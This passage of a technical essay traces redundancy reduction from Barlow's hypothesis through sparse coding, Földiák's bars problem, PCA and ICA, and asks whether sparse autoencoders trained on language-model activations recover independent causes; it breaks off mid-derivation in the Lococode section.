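# Redundancy reduction, the bars problem and whether sparse autoencoders recover independent causes

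## Redundancy, independent causes and sparse features

The bars problem is an artificial test of unsupervised learning, in which a method must find structure in unlabelled data. The data are images of overlapping horizontal and vertical bars, and the method must identify the individual bars. Researchers have used the test since 1990 to compare neural networks and statistical methods, because whoever makes the images knows exactly what a method should find. Sparse autoencoders are a much newer tool. Researchers train these small networks on the internal activity of a large neural network, such as a language model, hoping to split that activity into parts a person can understand. Nobody has a list of the parts that a sparse autoencoder should find in a language model. Both the test and the tool go back to an idea about perception that the Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow put forward around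 1960. He proposed that much of any one signal reaching the brain is predictable from the others, and that a good representation would exploit this regularity.

### Barlow's hypothesis

Barlow published the idea in 1959, in the proceedings of a National Physical Laboratory symposium on the mechanisation of thought processes. The psychologist Fred Attneave had argued for something close to it in 1954. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), Barlow asked what purpose is served by sensory relays, the stations where nerve cells pass signals on towards the brain. He gave most space to the answer that relays recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing comparatively little information. A relay could also reduce traffic by detecting a few key signals and discarding everything else, much as a frog's eye seems to pick out small moving objects that may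 be prey. A redundancy-reducing code, however, is ideally reversible. Barlow compared it to a morning paper, which doesn't report that the sun set last night because readers can infer that it did.

Information theory supplies the measure. The entropy of a signal $x$ is

$$H(x) = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 p(v),$$

where $v$ runs over the signal's possible values and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A signal that is on one time in ten has only 0.47 bits, since a guess of "off" is usually right. Several signals together have a joint entropy, which the same formula gives from the probabilities of whole combinations. The joint entropy never exceeds the sum of the separate entropies, and it equals that sum only if the signals are statistically independent. The gap is the redundancy:

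$$R = \sum_i H(x_i) - H(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

A factorial code is a representation that keeps the information in the data and has $R = 0$. It is called factorial because the probability of any combination is then the product of the individual probabilities, $P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i)$.

Barlow's own smallest example shows how recoding gets there. Two fibres, A and B, enter a relay, and two fibres, X and Y, leave it. In a short interval each fibre carries one impulse or none, so there are four possible input messages and 24 reversible ways of assigning outputs to them. His rule gives the commonest message the output with no impulses and the rarest message the output with two. He considered the case where both inputs are infrequent and B hardly ever fires without A. The following probabilities fit that description:

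| Input | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.81 | neither |
| A alone | 0.09 | X alone |
| A and B | 0.09 | Y alone |
| B alone | 0.01 | X and Y |

A fires in 18% of intervals and B in 10%. If they were independent, they would fire together in 1.8% of intervals, but they do so in 9%. Their separate entropies of 0.680 and 0.469 bits sum to 1.149 bits, and their joint entropy is 0.938 bits, so the redundancy is 0.211 bits. The output fibres X and Y each fire in 10% of intervals and fire together in 1%, as independence requires. Their separate entropies sum to 0.938 bits, and the joint entropy is still 0.938 bits because the code is reversible, so the redundancy is zero. The average number of impulses per interval also falls from 0.28 to 0.20. X fires when A and B differ, which Barlow remarked nobody could describe adequately in terms of either input alone.

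The word "redundancy" also has a wider meaning, and the difference explains a good deal of the later confusion. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, compared the joint entropy $H$ with the capacity $C$ of the channel, the most it could ever carry, and took $1 - H/C$. The physicist Joseph Atick split this quantity into two parts. In Atick's *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (1992) it reads

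$$1-\frac{H}{C} = \frac{1}{C}\Big(C-\sum_i H(x_i)\Big) + \frac{1}{C}\Big(\sum_i H(x_i)-H\Big).$$

The left bracket measures how unequally the signals use their possible values, and the right bracket is $R$, the dependence between signals. For written English, Atick put the part due to unequal use of letters at about 15% and the part due to dependence between letters at about 55%. For Barlow's two fibres, with a capacity of 2 bits, the total is 53.1% before recoding, of which dependence makes up 10.6 points. After recoding the total is still 53.1%, and all of it is unequal use. A factorial code on the same number of fibres therefore moves redundancy from one place to another without getting rid of any. (Barlow's 1961 formula lets capacity depend on the average firing rate, and by that measure the redundancy in the example does drop, from about 20% to zero.)

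### Why independence might help a learner

By 1989 Barlow had a better reason for wanting independent elements than saving impulses. To learn whether an event predicts food, an animal has to know how often the event happens anyway. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, pointed out that if the elements of a representation occur independently, the prior probability of any logical function of them can be calculated from the probabilities of the single elements. The animal then needs no separate record of how often "red and moving but not loud" occurs. For 20 on-off elements, the full table of combinations has 1,048,575 free entries if the dependences are arbitrary, but 20 probabilities are enough if the elements are independent. Barlow's *Unsupervised Learning* (1989) concluded that an animal with such a representation can form associations with logical functions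 of the elements as well as with the elements themselves.

The search for a minimum entropy code holds the joint entropy fixed, so that no information is lost, and makes the sum of the separate entropies as small as possible. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison approximated such a code for keyboard characters by repeatedly recoding pairs and triples of bits from an original 7-bit code. Trying every code is infeasible for groups larger than triples, because there are $(2^n)!$ reversible codes for $n$ binary inputs, which is 24 for two inputs, 40,320 for three and about $2.6\times10^{35}$ for five. Learning such a code from data therefore requires searching a narrow family of codes, and for most of the later history that family has been linear.

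Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, took back part of the original hypothesis, saying it had been wrong to stress compression and economy in the number of neurons. One reason was that the two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex alone probably has about a billion neurons. Since capacity increases from the optic nerves to the cortex but information cannot, redundancy in Shannon's sense must increase too. Barlow had once hoped to save the hypothesis by supposing that most cortical neurons almost never fire, but estimates of firing rates rose as experimenters began recording from animals without anaesthesia.

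His other reason was that a tightly compressed code makes it hard to count how often a message occurs. Such a code typically has many elements active at once, each taking part in many messages. To count one message, the brain would have to combine the activity of elements that other messages also activate, which makes the estimate noisy. In a simple model, reliably counting $R$ states takes about $R$ elements, while $\log_2 R$ are enough to tell them apart. With 1,024 states, that is roughly a thousand elements versus ten.

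Barlow still thought redundancy was important, but he emphasized "knowledge and recognition of the redundancy, not its reduction", because animals learn about their surroundings from regularities in the input. Coding should turn hidden redundancy, the dependence between elements, into manifest redundancy, the unequal frequencies of single elements, which can be read off directly. The two-fibre example shows this shift in numbers. Coding should also reduce the number of *active* neurons, even if the total number grows. Barlow was less sure how to measure redundancy, because negative correlations between elements reduce overlap and so make counting easier, yet they add to redundancy as the entropies define it.

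### Independent elements and true causes

The elements of a code can be independent without corresponding to the causes that produced the data. Reducing redundancy and finding causes are separate goals, as the two-fibre table shows. They are easy to confuse, and Barlow himself connected the exploitation of redundancy with factor analysis and other methods that look for hidden factors behind data.

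Suppose that two independent hidden switches, each on 10% of the time, produced the table. Fibre B copies one switch, and fibre A fires when exactly one of the two is on. Then X and Y are the switches, and the factorial code has recovered the causes. Now suppose instead that A signals a mouth and B a nose, which occur together because faces have both. The probabilities can be exactly the same, in which case the same recoding still has zero redundancy, but X now stands for "a mouth without a nose, or a nose without a mouth", which is not a cause of anything. No statistic of A and B alone can distinguish these cases. More generally, if the true causes depend on one another, the representation that lists them has $R > 0$, so a method that reaches $R = 0$ has found something other than those causes.

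The example of the nose and mouth comes from Hinton and Sejnowski (1999), in *Unsupervised learning*. They note that the two are highly correlated in images but approximately independent *given the face*, and conclude that features in one layer of a model need only be independent once the layer above is known. They also recommend viewing all such methods as fitting a generative model, an explicit account of how hidden variables produce the data. This makes the assumptions about the causes visible, and the two models that matter most here differ in just a few of them.

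Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes

$$x = As,$$

where $x$ is the observed vector, $s$ holds the hidden sources and $A$ is an unknown mixing matrix. In the basic version there are as many sources as measurements, as with three voices and three microphones. The sources must be statistically independent and non-Gaussian; with Gaussian sources of equal variance, any rotation of them would be just as independent, and the data could not single out the right one. ICA looks for an unmixing matrix $W$ such that the entries of $Wx$ are as independent as possible. If the model holds, $W$ recovers the sources up to their order and scale.

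Dictionary learning, or sparse coding, assumes

$$x = Ds \quad\text{with } s \text{ sparse},$$

usually with some noise added. The columns of $D$ are the atoms of the dictionary, and each data point uses only a few of them. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), learned the dictionary by minimising

$$E = \lVert x - Ds\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(s_i),$$

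where the squared term keeps the information and $S$ is a penalty on activity such as $|s_i|$ or $\log(1+s_i^2)$. Learning alternates between two steps. For each image the algorithm holds $D$ still and finds the best coefficients $s$; then, over many images, it shifts $D$ to reduce the error that remains. The authors' reason for wanting sparseness was Barlow's: they were after a code with low separate entropies and took sparseness as one specific way to get it.

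Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, call a dictionary overcomplete when it has more atoms than the data have dimensions. The atoms then overlap, and infinitely many choices of $s$ reproduce the same $x$, so the sparseness penalty determines which one is used. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, showed that sparse coding is closely related to ICA. In probabilistic terms, the penalty is an assumption that the coefficients are independent and mostly near zero, and both methods look for the dictionary that makes the data most likely. ICA is the special case with a square matrix and no noise. Independence is an assumption in both methods, and Olshausen acknowledged that an independent linear code may not be attainable for natural images.

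In their 1996 experiments, Olshausen and Field first tested their algorithm on artificial images made from components they had chosen: single pixels, then gratings, then overlapping striped patches known as Gabor functions. The learned atoms matched the components in all three sets. Olshausen and Field then trained 192 atoms on 16 by 16 pixel patches of photographs of the American northwest. These atoms came out as localised, oriented patterns, similar to the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. The average entropy of a coefficient fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. There is no list of the true components of a photograph, so they had to compare the atoms with neurons instead. Extending the result from the test images to photographs relies on the guess that scenes are also sums of a few sparse components.

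### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

A sparse autoencoder applies the same model to a different kind of data. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, the template is that of classical sparse coding, but the data points are internal activations of a neural network in place of images or sounds. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. Researchers collect a great many of these vectors from one place in the model and train on them a network with one wide hidden layer. In its basic form this computes

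$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The encoder on the left produces $m$ hidden values, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and the decoder on the right rebuilds the activation from them. Each hidden unit is a latent, and its column of $W_d$ plays the part of a dictionary atom. The classic loss, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives it, is the average of

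$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

with $\lVert z\rVert_1$ the sum of the absolute hidden values; many later variants enforce sparsity in other ways. The main practical difference from Olshausen and Field is speed. Their algorithm solves a small optimisation problem for every image, whereas the encoder has to get the coefficients in a single pass.

Neither term of the loss measures whether latents are independent or correspond to causes. Suppose two features point in perpendicular directions and always occur together, each with strength 1, and all decoder vectors have a fixed length of 1. (Without some such constraint, the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the vectors.) Two separate latents add $1+1=2$ to the penalty, while one latent that points midway between them reconstructs the data equally well and adds only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.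 The loss is therefore lower when the sparse autoencoder merges the features. If the features are rare and independent, a latent for the pair lowers the penalty only on the few inputs that contain both, and it would usually reduce the loss more by representing something else. Whether a sparse autoencoder finds causes thus depends on how the causes occur together, as it did for factorial codes, though for a somewhat different reason.

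Why should anyone expect more features than dimensions in the first place? The usual answer is superposition. Individual neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things, and Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), proposed that this happens because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the hidden vector is

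$$h = Wf = \sum_{i} f_i w_i,$$

with $f_i$ the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its direction. This is the dictionary model again, with the network as the party that chose the dictionary.

Three features in a plane show how sharing dimensions causes errors. Suppose their directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, and we read each feature back by taking the dot product of $h$ with its direction. If only one feature is on, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two errors. If two are on at that strength, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features are read at half strength. If all three are on, they cancel and $h$ is zero. When each feature is on independently 5% of the time, two or more are on together for fewer than one input in a hundred, so these errors are rare enough to make sharing the plane worthwhile.

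Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial sparse features and found that the features do share dimensions this way, with their directions forming regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. They also called it "very unclear" what generalises to real networks. Results from sparse coding give some reason to hope that the features can be recovered. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can read back every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features, while sparse optimisation can manage with a linear width, up to a logarithmic factor. But these guarantees cover recovering feature values when the directions are known, and in a trained network the directions are usually unknown too.

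Some features may not have a linear direction at all. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form looks false. Language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, and at least one recurrent network stores the position of a token in concentric shells. The weak form has plenty of support, including evidence from sentiment and the latitude of places, but it is hard to refute because a failure for one feature doesn't rule out linear directions for others. Whether a representation looks linear can also depend on which variable is tested. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear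 readouts of black against white discs were only 62 to 75% accurate, while readouts of "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. An experimenter who tested only colour would have underestimated how linear the network is.

In the bars problem, the experimenter knows what the causes are and how many there are before training starts, and the causes switch on independently. We have no such list of causes for a language model. The things that texts describe tend to occur together, as noses and mouths do, and the model may not represent all of them as directions. It is therefore unclear whether the bars problem, or a modern test on the same plan, can serve as a controlled benchmark for sparse autoencoders. If a sparse autoencoder recovers every planted cause, it is not obvious how much more anyone should trust its latents on a language model. If it misses some, the method may be at fault, or the test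 may mix causes in a way that no trained network does.

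## Földiák's 1990 network and the original bars problem

Harpur (1997), in a Cambridge thesis on unsupervised learning, traces the bars problem to an easier experiment with horizontal and vertical lines that David Rumelhart and David Zipser introduced in 1985. Peter Földiák extended it in 1990 to images in which several lines appear at once. Such images were difficult for many networks of the time, which let only the most strongly driven unit respond. A network of this kind can give every line its own unit if lines appear one at a time, but when lines are superimposed it needs a unit for every combination. Földiák, who had written with Barlow on decorrelation in the cortex the year before, wanted a network that would learn to respond with several units at once, one for each line present.

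### The task and its redundancy

In the standard version, which Spratling (2006), in *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, credits to Földiák, each image has 8 by 8 pixels. There are 16 possible bars, eight horizontal and eight vertical, each one pixel wide and running right across the image. Each bar is present with probability 1/8, independently of the others. Write $r_a=1$ if the bar in row $a$ is present and $c_b=1$ if the bar in column $b$ is, and zero otherwise. The pixel where they meet is then

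$$x_{ab} = 1-(1-r_a)(1-c_b),$$

which is 1 if either bar is present and also if both are. So a crossing is no brighter than the rest of a bar, and the image isn't quite the sum of its bars, as the dictionary model would have it. The discrepancy is small, since an average image has two bars and one crossing pixel. About 12% of images are blank, 27% contain a single bar and 61% contain two or more.

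There are $2^{16}=65{,}536$ sets of bars but, as Harpur notes, only 65,026 distinct images, because every set that contains all eight rows or all eight columns fills the image. In every other set, at least one row and one column are missing. The pixels along a missing row show which columns are present, and those along a missing column show which rows are. A filled image occurs about once in eight million draws, so the images preserve almost all the information about the bars.

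This makes the redundancy easy to work out. A bar has an entropy of 0.544 bits, and since the bars are independent their entropies add:

$$H(\text{image}) \approx 16 \times 0.544 = 8.70 \text{ bits}.$$

A pixel is off only if both of its bars are absent, so it is on with probability $1-(7/8)^2 = 15/64$, or 23.4%. That gives each pixel an entropy of 0.786 bits, and hence

$$R = 64\times 0.786 - 8.70 = 50.28-8.70 = 41.58 \text{ bits}.$$

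The separate pixel entropies therefore add up to almost six times the entropy of the whole image. A factorial code with one on-off element per bar has $R=0$. Its elements are also the true causes here, because the experimenter made the causes independent, so the ambiguity of the mouth and nose doesn't arise.

### Three local learning rules

Földiák's network has 64 inputs, one for each pixel, and 16 output units. Every input connects to every output unit through a feedforward weight $q_{ij}$, and the output units connect to one another through lateral weights $w_{ij}$, which are zero or negative and so can only inhibit. Each output unit also has a threshold $t_i$. When an image arrives, the units influence one another until their activities settle, according to

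$$\frac{dy_i^*}{dt} = f\Big(\sum_j q_{ij}x_j+\sum_j w_{ij}y_j^*-t_i\Big)-y_i^*, \qquad f(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda u}}.$$

The function $f$ squeezes the total input into the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how abruptly it does so. The settled value, rounded to 0 or 1, is the unit's output $y_i$. The network then changes its weights and thresholds slightly and goes on to the next image:

$$\begin{aligned}
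\Delta q_{ij} &= \beta\, y_i\,(x_j-q_{ij}),\\
\Delta w_{ij} &= -\alpha\,(y_iy_j-p^2) \quad (i\neq j),\\
\Delta t_i &= \gamma\,(y_i-p).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are small learning rates and $p$ is a target firing rate.

The threshold rule is the simplest. With $p=1/8$, the threshold goes up by $7\gamma/8$ each time the unit fires and down by $\gamma/8$ each time it doesn't. These changes balance when the unit fires for one image in eight.

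The lateral rule does the same for pairs of units. If two units fire together, the inhibition between them grows by $63\alpha/64$, and after any other image it weakens by $\alpha/64$. The inhibition stops changing on average when the units fire together once in 64 images, as two independent units would if each fired for 1/8 of images. Researchers call the rule anti-Hebbian because joint firing makes the connection more negative, whereas Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the first cell repeatedly helps to fire the second.

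Published versions of this rule differ in sign, which can mislead anyone who wants to rebuild the network. The rule needs a minus sign whenever the lateral input is added in the equation for the activities. 伊達 (2007), in *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)*, a set of Japanese lecture notes on the network, adds the lateral input but prints the rule without the minus, as $\Delta w_{ij}=\alpha(y_iy_j-p^2)$. Taken literally, this would make units that fire together excite each other and so fire together even more. Seung (2018), in *Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network with Hebbian excitatory and anti-Hebbian inhibitory*, also omits the minus but subtracts the lateral input, so a larger weight means stronger inhibition. Seung also explains that Földiák's term meant a negative number becoming more negative. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity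 and spiking neurons*, likewise treat the weight as the strength of an inhibitory connection.

The feedforward rule is Hebbian and changes a unit's weights only when the unit fires, moving them a little towards the current image. Each weight therefore approaches the average value of its pixel over the images that make the unit fire. For a unit that fires exactly when the bar in row 3 is present, the eight weights from row 3 approach 1. The other 56 approach 15/64, because the remaining bars still appear at their usual rate.

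This also suggests how a unit specialises. Suppose its random initial weights make it slightly more likely to fire when row 3 is present. The pixels of row 3 are then on more often than others in the images it learns from, so the weights from that row grow and the unit responds to it more selectively. If a second unit starts to respond to the same bar, the two fire together far more often than once in 64 images, and the inhibition between them increases until one of them rarely fires for row 3. That unit's threshold then falls, and it starts to respond to something else.

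Once the bars are learned, lateral inhibition also helps the network detect which ones are present. When row 3 appears alone, its unit receives a feedforward input of 8. An image with two other rows and two columns has 28 pixels on, two of them in row 3, and gives the same unit an input of $2+26\times15/64 = 8.09$. No threshold on the feedforward input could therefore make the unit respond to the first image but not the second. But the units for the four bars in the second image can inhibit the row 3 unit, which lets the network tell the two images apart.

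### How the rules relate to Barlow's programme

In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, Földiák (2002) wrote that the Hebbian connections detect features that are unlikely to be accidental, the thresholds keep the proportion of active units low, and the anti-Hebbian connections keep redundancy low. The role of the Hebbian connections comes from Barlow's advice to look for "suspicious coincidences", of which the bars are an extreme case. If pixels were independent, all eight in a given row would be on together in about nine images out of a million, but they are on together in one image out of eight, nearly 14,000 times as often.

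The lateral rule constrains only pairs of units. If two on-off units each fire at rate $p$, a joint rate of $p^2$ means they are exactly independent, because it fixes the probabilities of all four combinations. But independence in every pair doesn't guarantee independence in larger groups. An example is two fair coins and a third signal that is on when exactly one coin shows heads. Every pair of the three is independent, but any two determine the third, so the redundancy is 1 bit. A network can therefore satisfy the rules on average without its code being factorial.

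No rule measures whether the code keeps the information in the image, the other half of Barlow's requirement. Sparse coding deals with this directly through the reconstruction error, and Zylberberg and colleagues worked out how close Földiák's kind of rule comes to doing the same. The usual sparse coding rule changes a weight in proportion to

$$y_i\Big(x_j-\sum_k y_kq_{kj}\Big),$$

where the bracket is the part of pixel $j$ that all the active units together fail to explain. A real synapse probably has no access to that sum, because it involves the weights of other, often distant, cells. Zylberberg and colleagues used $y_i(x_j-y_iq_{ij})$, which needs only the activity on either side of the connection and its present strength. For outputs of 0 or 1, this is exactly Földiák's feedforward rule. They showed that the local rule approximates the other one, averaged over several images, when activity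 is very sparse and uncorrelated.

The bars are not very sparse. When one is present, on average 1.9 others are too, and the local rule lets a unit learn from all of them, which produces the stray weights of 15/64. The network can still find the right bars, but its weights are not a clean dictionary like a sparse autoencoder's decoder, which would have little reason to include faint traces of the other bars with each one.

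### What the sixteen units learned

Földiák plotted the feedforward weights at the start and after 400, 800 and 1,200 training steps. By the end, each of the 16 units represented a different bar, and the network coded an image by switching on the units for its bars. It had trained on at most 1,200 different images, less than 2% of those possible, so it had not simply stored every possible image.

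The second simulation in the same paper used printed characters, and there the result was less tidy. According to 伊達, Földiák showed a network with 120 inputs and 16 outputs the 82 characters of a computer font, at the frequencies with which they occur in an English text. The entropies before and after coding were as follows (the redundancy is the difference between the first two columns):

| | Sum of separate entropies | Joint entropy | Redundancy |
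|---|---|---|---|
| 120 pixels | 24.14 bits | 4.34 bits | 19.80 bits |
| 16 output units | 5.86 bits | 4.22 bits | 1.64 bits |

The network removed most of the redundancy and lost just 0.12 bits of information, although it had only 48 different outputs for the 82 characters. For example, k, B, R and F all produced the same output. Common characters tended to get outputs with fewer active units, much as Barlow had proposed for nerve impulses. But 1.64 bits of redundancy remained, and there is no agreed list of independent causes behind a font, so we can't tell from the entropies whether the 16 units found the right features, whereas for the bars we can check by looking at what the units learned.

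The network's success on bars also depended partly on two numbers that Földiák supplied. He gave it 16 output units, as many as there are bars, and set the target firing rate $p$ to 1/8, the probability that a bar appears. Sixteen units that each fire at a rate of 1/8 can carry at most 8.70 bits, and only if they are independent. The images have exactly this entropy, so a network that meets its firing targets must find a factorial code or lose information. With a target of 1/16, the limit would be 5.40 bits, and a unit could fire for at most half of the appearances of its bar, whatever its weights. With a target of 1/4, at least half of a unit's firing would have to occur when its bar was absent.

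The number of units may matter less than the firing rate. Harpur trained a different network on the same grid, with a bar probability of 0.3, and varied the number of output units from 8 to 64. This network reconstructs the image as a sum of non-negative features. With more than 16 units, it always found all 16 bars, and the spare units either represented combinations of bars or remained almost unused. With fewer than 16, most units still represented one bar, with faint traces of the missing ones. Harpur's network has no target firing rate, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to Földiák's network when $p$ is wrong.

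The bars problem was designed so that $p$ matched how often each bar appeared, but the right value for natural images is unknown. Zylberberg and colleagues chose 0.05 spikes per image for a network of 1,536 units trained on photograph patches, and obtained receptive fields with the variety of shapes found in macaque visual cortex. All the units had this target, but their actual firing rates varied widely, partly because each learning step changes the thresholds by a finite amount. A single value of $p$ is therefore a looser constraint in practice than the equations imply, but it is still an assumption about how often causes occur.

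### Why principal component analysis cannot single out bars

The network's success would count for little if a standard statistical method could easily do the same task. The obvious method to consider is principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by a set of perpendicular directions. The first is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to all those before it. Keeping the first $n$ directions gives the smallest squared reconstruction error that any $n$ directions can achieve. Harpur derives them as the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are the directions that the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, is the variance along that direction.

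For the bars, the covariance matrix can be written down exactly. Each pixel has a variance of $\tfrac{15}{64}\times\tfrac{49}{64}=0.1794$. Two pixels in the same row are both off if that row and both columns are absent, which has probability $(7/8)^3$. If they were independent the probability would be $(7/8)^4$. The difference is their covariance,

$$(7/8)^3-(7/8)^4 = 343/4096 = 0.0837,$$

and the same holds for two pixels in the same column. Pixels that share neither a row nor a column depend on entirely different bars, so their covariance is zero.

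Multiplying a pattern by this matrix replaces each pixel's value with 0.1794 times itself plus 0.0837 times the sum of its 14 neighbours in the same row and column. If all pixels have the same value, this scales the pattern by $0.1794+14\times0.0837=1.352$. If each row has a single value and the eight row values add up to zero, a pixel's seven neighbours along the row share its value and the seven along the column add up to minus that value, so the factor is $0.1794+(7-1)\times0.0837=0.682$. There are seven independent patterns like this for rows and seven for columns. The remaining patterns sum to zero along every row and every column, so their factor is $0.1794-2\times0.0837=0.012$.

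| Pattern | Number | Variance along each | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels equal | 1 | 1.352 | 11.8% |
| Whole rows or whole columns, summing to zero | 14 | 0.682 | 83.1% |
| Zero sum along every row and column | 49 | 0.012 | 5.1% |

The variances add up to 11.48, which matches the total for 64 pixels with a variance of 0.1794 each. The 49 small variances come entirely from crossings between bars, and would be zero if brightness added up there.

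PCA thus finds that 15 dimensions hold 95% of the variance. The first component is overall brightness, roughly a count of the bars. The next 14 directions tie in variance, so PCA cannot choose among them. Let $A$ be the pattern with row 1 bright and row 2 equally dark, and $B$ the pattern with column 1 bright and column 2 equally dark, both scaled to length 1. The data have variance 0.682 along each, and the two coefficients are uncorrelated. The same is true of $(A+B)/\sqrt2$ and $(A-B)/\sqrt2$, each of which mixes four bars. Any rotation within the 14 dimensions does equally well. In a finite sample the 14 variances will differ slightly by chance, so PCA will return a definite answer, but a fresh sample would generally give a different one.

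No rotation would produce the bars. A single bar combines overall brightness and contrast, so it isn't an eigenvector. There are also 16 bars but only 15 dimensions with large variance, since the eight rows add up to the same filled image as the eight columns. The bars also aren't all perpendicular, because every row shares a pixel with every column.

Any method that only removes correlations has the same problem. Harpur points out that uncorrelated coefficients need not be independent, and that there is a continuum of ways to make coefficients uncorrelated, from which PCA selects one by requiring its axes to be at right angles. In 1989 Földiák had built a linear network with Hebbian feedforward and anti-Hebbian lateral connections, which Harpur lists among the neural versions of PCA. The 1990 network kept both kinds of connection and added adjustable thresholds and nearly all-or-none outputs.

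Those additions make learning sensitive to more than variances and covariances. Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020), in *Sparse coding with a somato-dendritic rule*, put Földiák's network at the start of a family that combines competition between units with projection pursuit, a search for directions along which the data are far from Gaussian. Summing the pixels of a single bar gives such a direction. The summed brightness of row 1's eight pixels is 8 whenever its bar is present. When the bar is absent, the sum is the number of columns present, which is two or fewer 93% of the time, so the values form two well-separated clumps. A direction that mixes many bars adds up many small contributions, so its values lie closer to a bell curve, even when its variance is the same.

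## Independent component analysis and Lococode on the 5 by 5 bars

ICA uses this tendency of mixtures to look Gaussian. If the data follow the linear model $x=As$, every weighted sum of the measurements is also a weighted sum of the sources, so an algorithm that searches for the least Gaussian weighted sums should find individual sources.

### When linear ICA recovers its sources

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the conditions under which this works. At most one of the independent sources may be Gaussian, and the linear mixing must be invertible, so there can be no more sources than measurements. The data then determine the sources except for their order and scale. For example, doubling a source and halving its column of $A$ leaves the data unchanged.

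Their proof shows why Gaussian sources are the exception. After removing correlations and giving all directions equal variance, which is called whitening, only a rotation $A$ remains unknown. Suppose the entries of $x$ are independent, as those of $s$ are. The logarithm of the density of $x$ is then a sum of functions of single entries, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. In terms of the sources, this means that

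$$A\,D\,A^{\top}$$

must be a diagonal matrix, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the second derivative of each source's log density. For Gaussian sources of equal variance, all entries of $D$ are the same constant, and every rotation satisfies the condition. For non-Gaussian sources the entries vary from point to point, so there is a point at which they all differ. There, a rotation keeps the matrix diagonal only if it reorders the axes or flips their signs. One Gaussian source does no harm, because its constant entry can still differ from the others. This version of the proof needs smooth densities, which on-off bars don't have, but an older theorem by Darmois and Skitovich covers them too.

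Having at most one Gaussian source does not guarantee that the mixing matrix can be recovered when there are more sources than measurements. Wang and Seigal (2024) worked out when it can be recovered in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*. Even when the matrix can be recovered, no linear map can turn $x$ back into $s$. An algorithm can also fail on data that do determine the sources, because identifiability is a property of the model.

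### Edge filters from photographs

The best-known success of ICA on images used data with no ground truth. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) took 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Their algorithm multiplies each patch $x$ by a matrix $W$, passes each output through a squashing function, and adjusts $W$ to maximise the joint entropy of the results. The joint entropy is the sum of the separate entropies minus the redundancy, so maximising it favours independent outputs. They presented this as a direct test of Barlow's proposal. If redundancy reduction explains the visual cortex, they reasoned, ICA on natural scenes should produce edge detectors.

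Most of the 144 ICA filters responded to an edge of one orientation in one part of the patch, much like Olshausen and Field's atoms. Their outputs were also sparser than those of PCA, with an average excess kurtosis of 10.04 compared with 3.74. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian and large for a signal that is usually near zero but occasionally extreme.

Bell and Sejnowski warned that "there may be no ICA solution" for a given set of data, and that an algorithm may miss a solution that exists. With photographs, it is hard to tell how close the filters came to a solution. The outputs of pairs of filters looked closer to independent than with PCA, but the size of that gain is disputed. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge wrote in *Natural Image Coding in V1* (2009) that some studies had found the dependence beyond simple correlations to be generally insignificant, while others reported that ICA gained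 more than 100%. The bars allow a stricter test because an experimenter can look for each bar in the filters.

### Lococode's search for cheap weights

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1998) ran that test in *Feature extraction through LOCOCODE* as part of a case for their own method. Lococode, short for "low-complexity coding and decoding", trains an autoencoder and favors networks whose weights take few bits to write down. A weight that must be correct to one part in a thousand needs about 10 bits, one that must be correct only to one part in four needs 2, and one with no effect on the output needs none.

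To find such networks, Lococode uses flat minimum search. This looks for a large box in the space of weights within which the network behaves almost identically. The longer a side of the box, the less precisely the corresponding weight has to be specified. Training minimises

$$E = E_q + \lambda B,$$

where $E_q$ is the squared reconstruction error and $B$ is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the box's volume. The experimenter sets a tolerable error, which the algorithm uses to adjust $\lambda$ during training. With $y_k$ for the outputs, $w_{ij}$ for the weights and $W$ for the number of weights,

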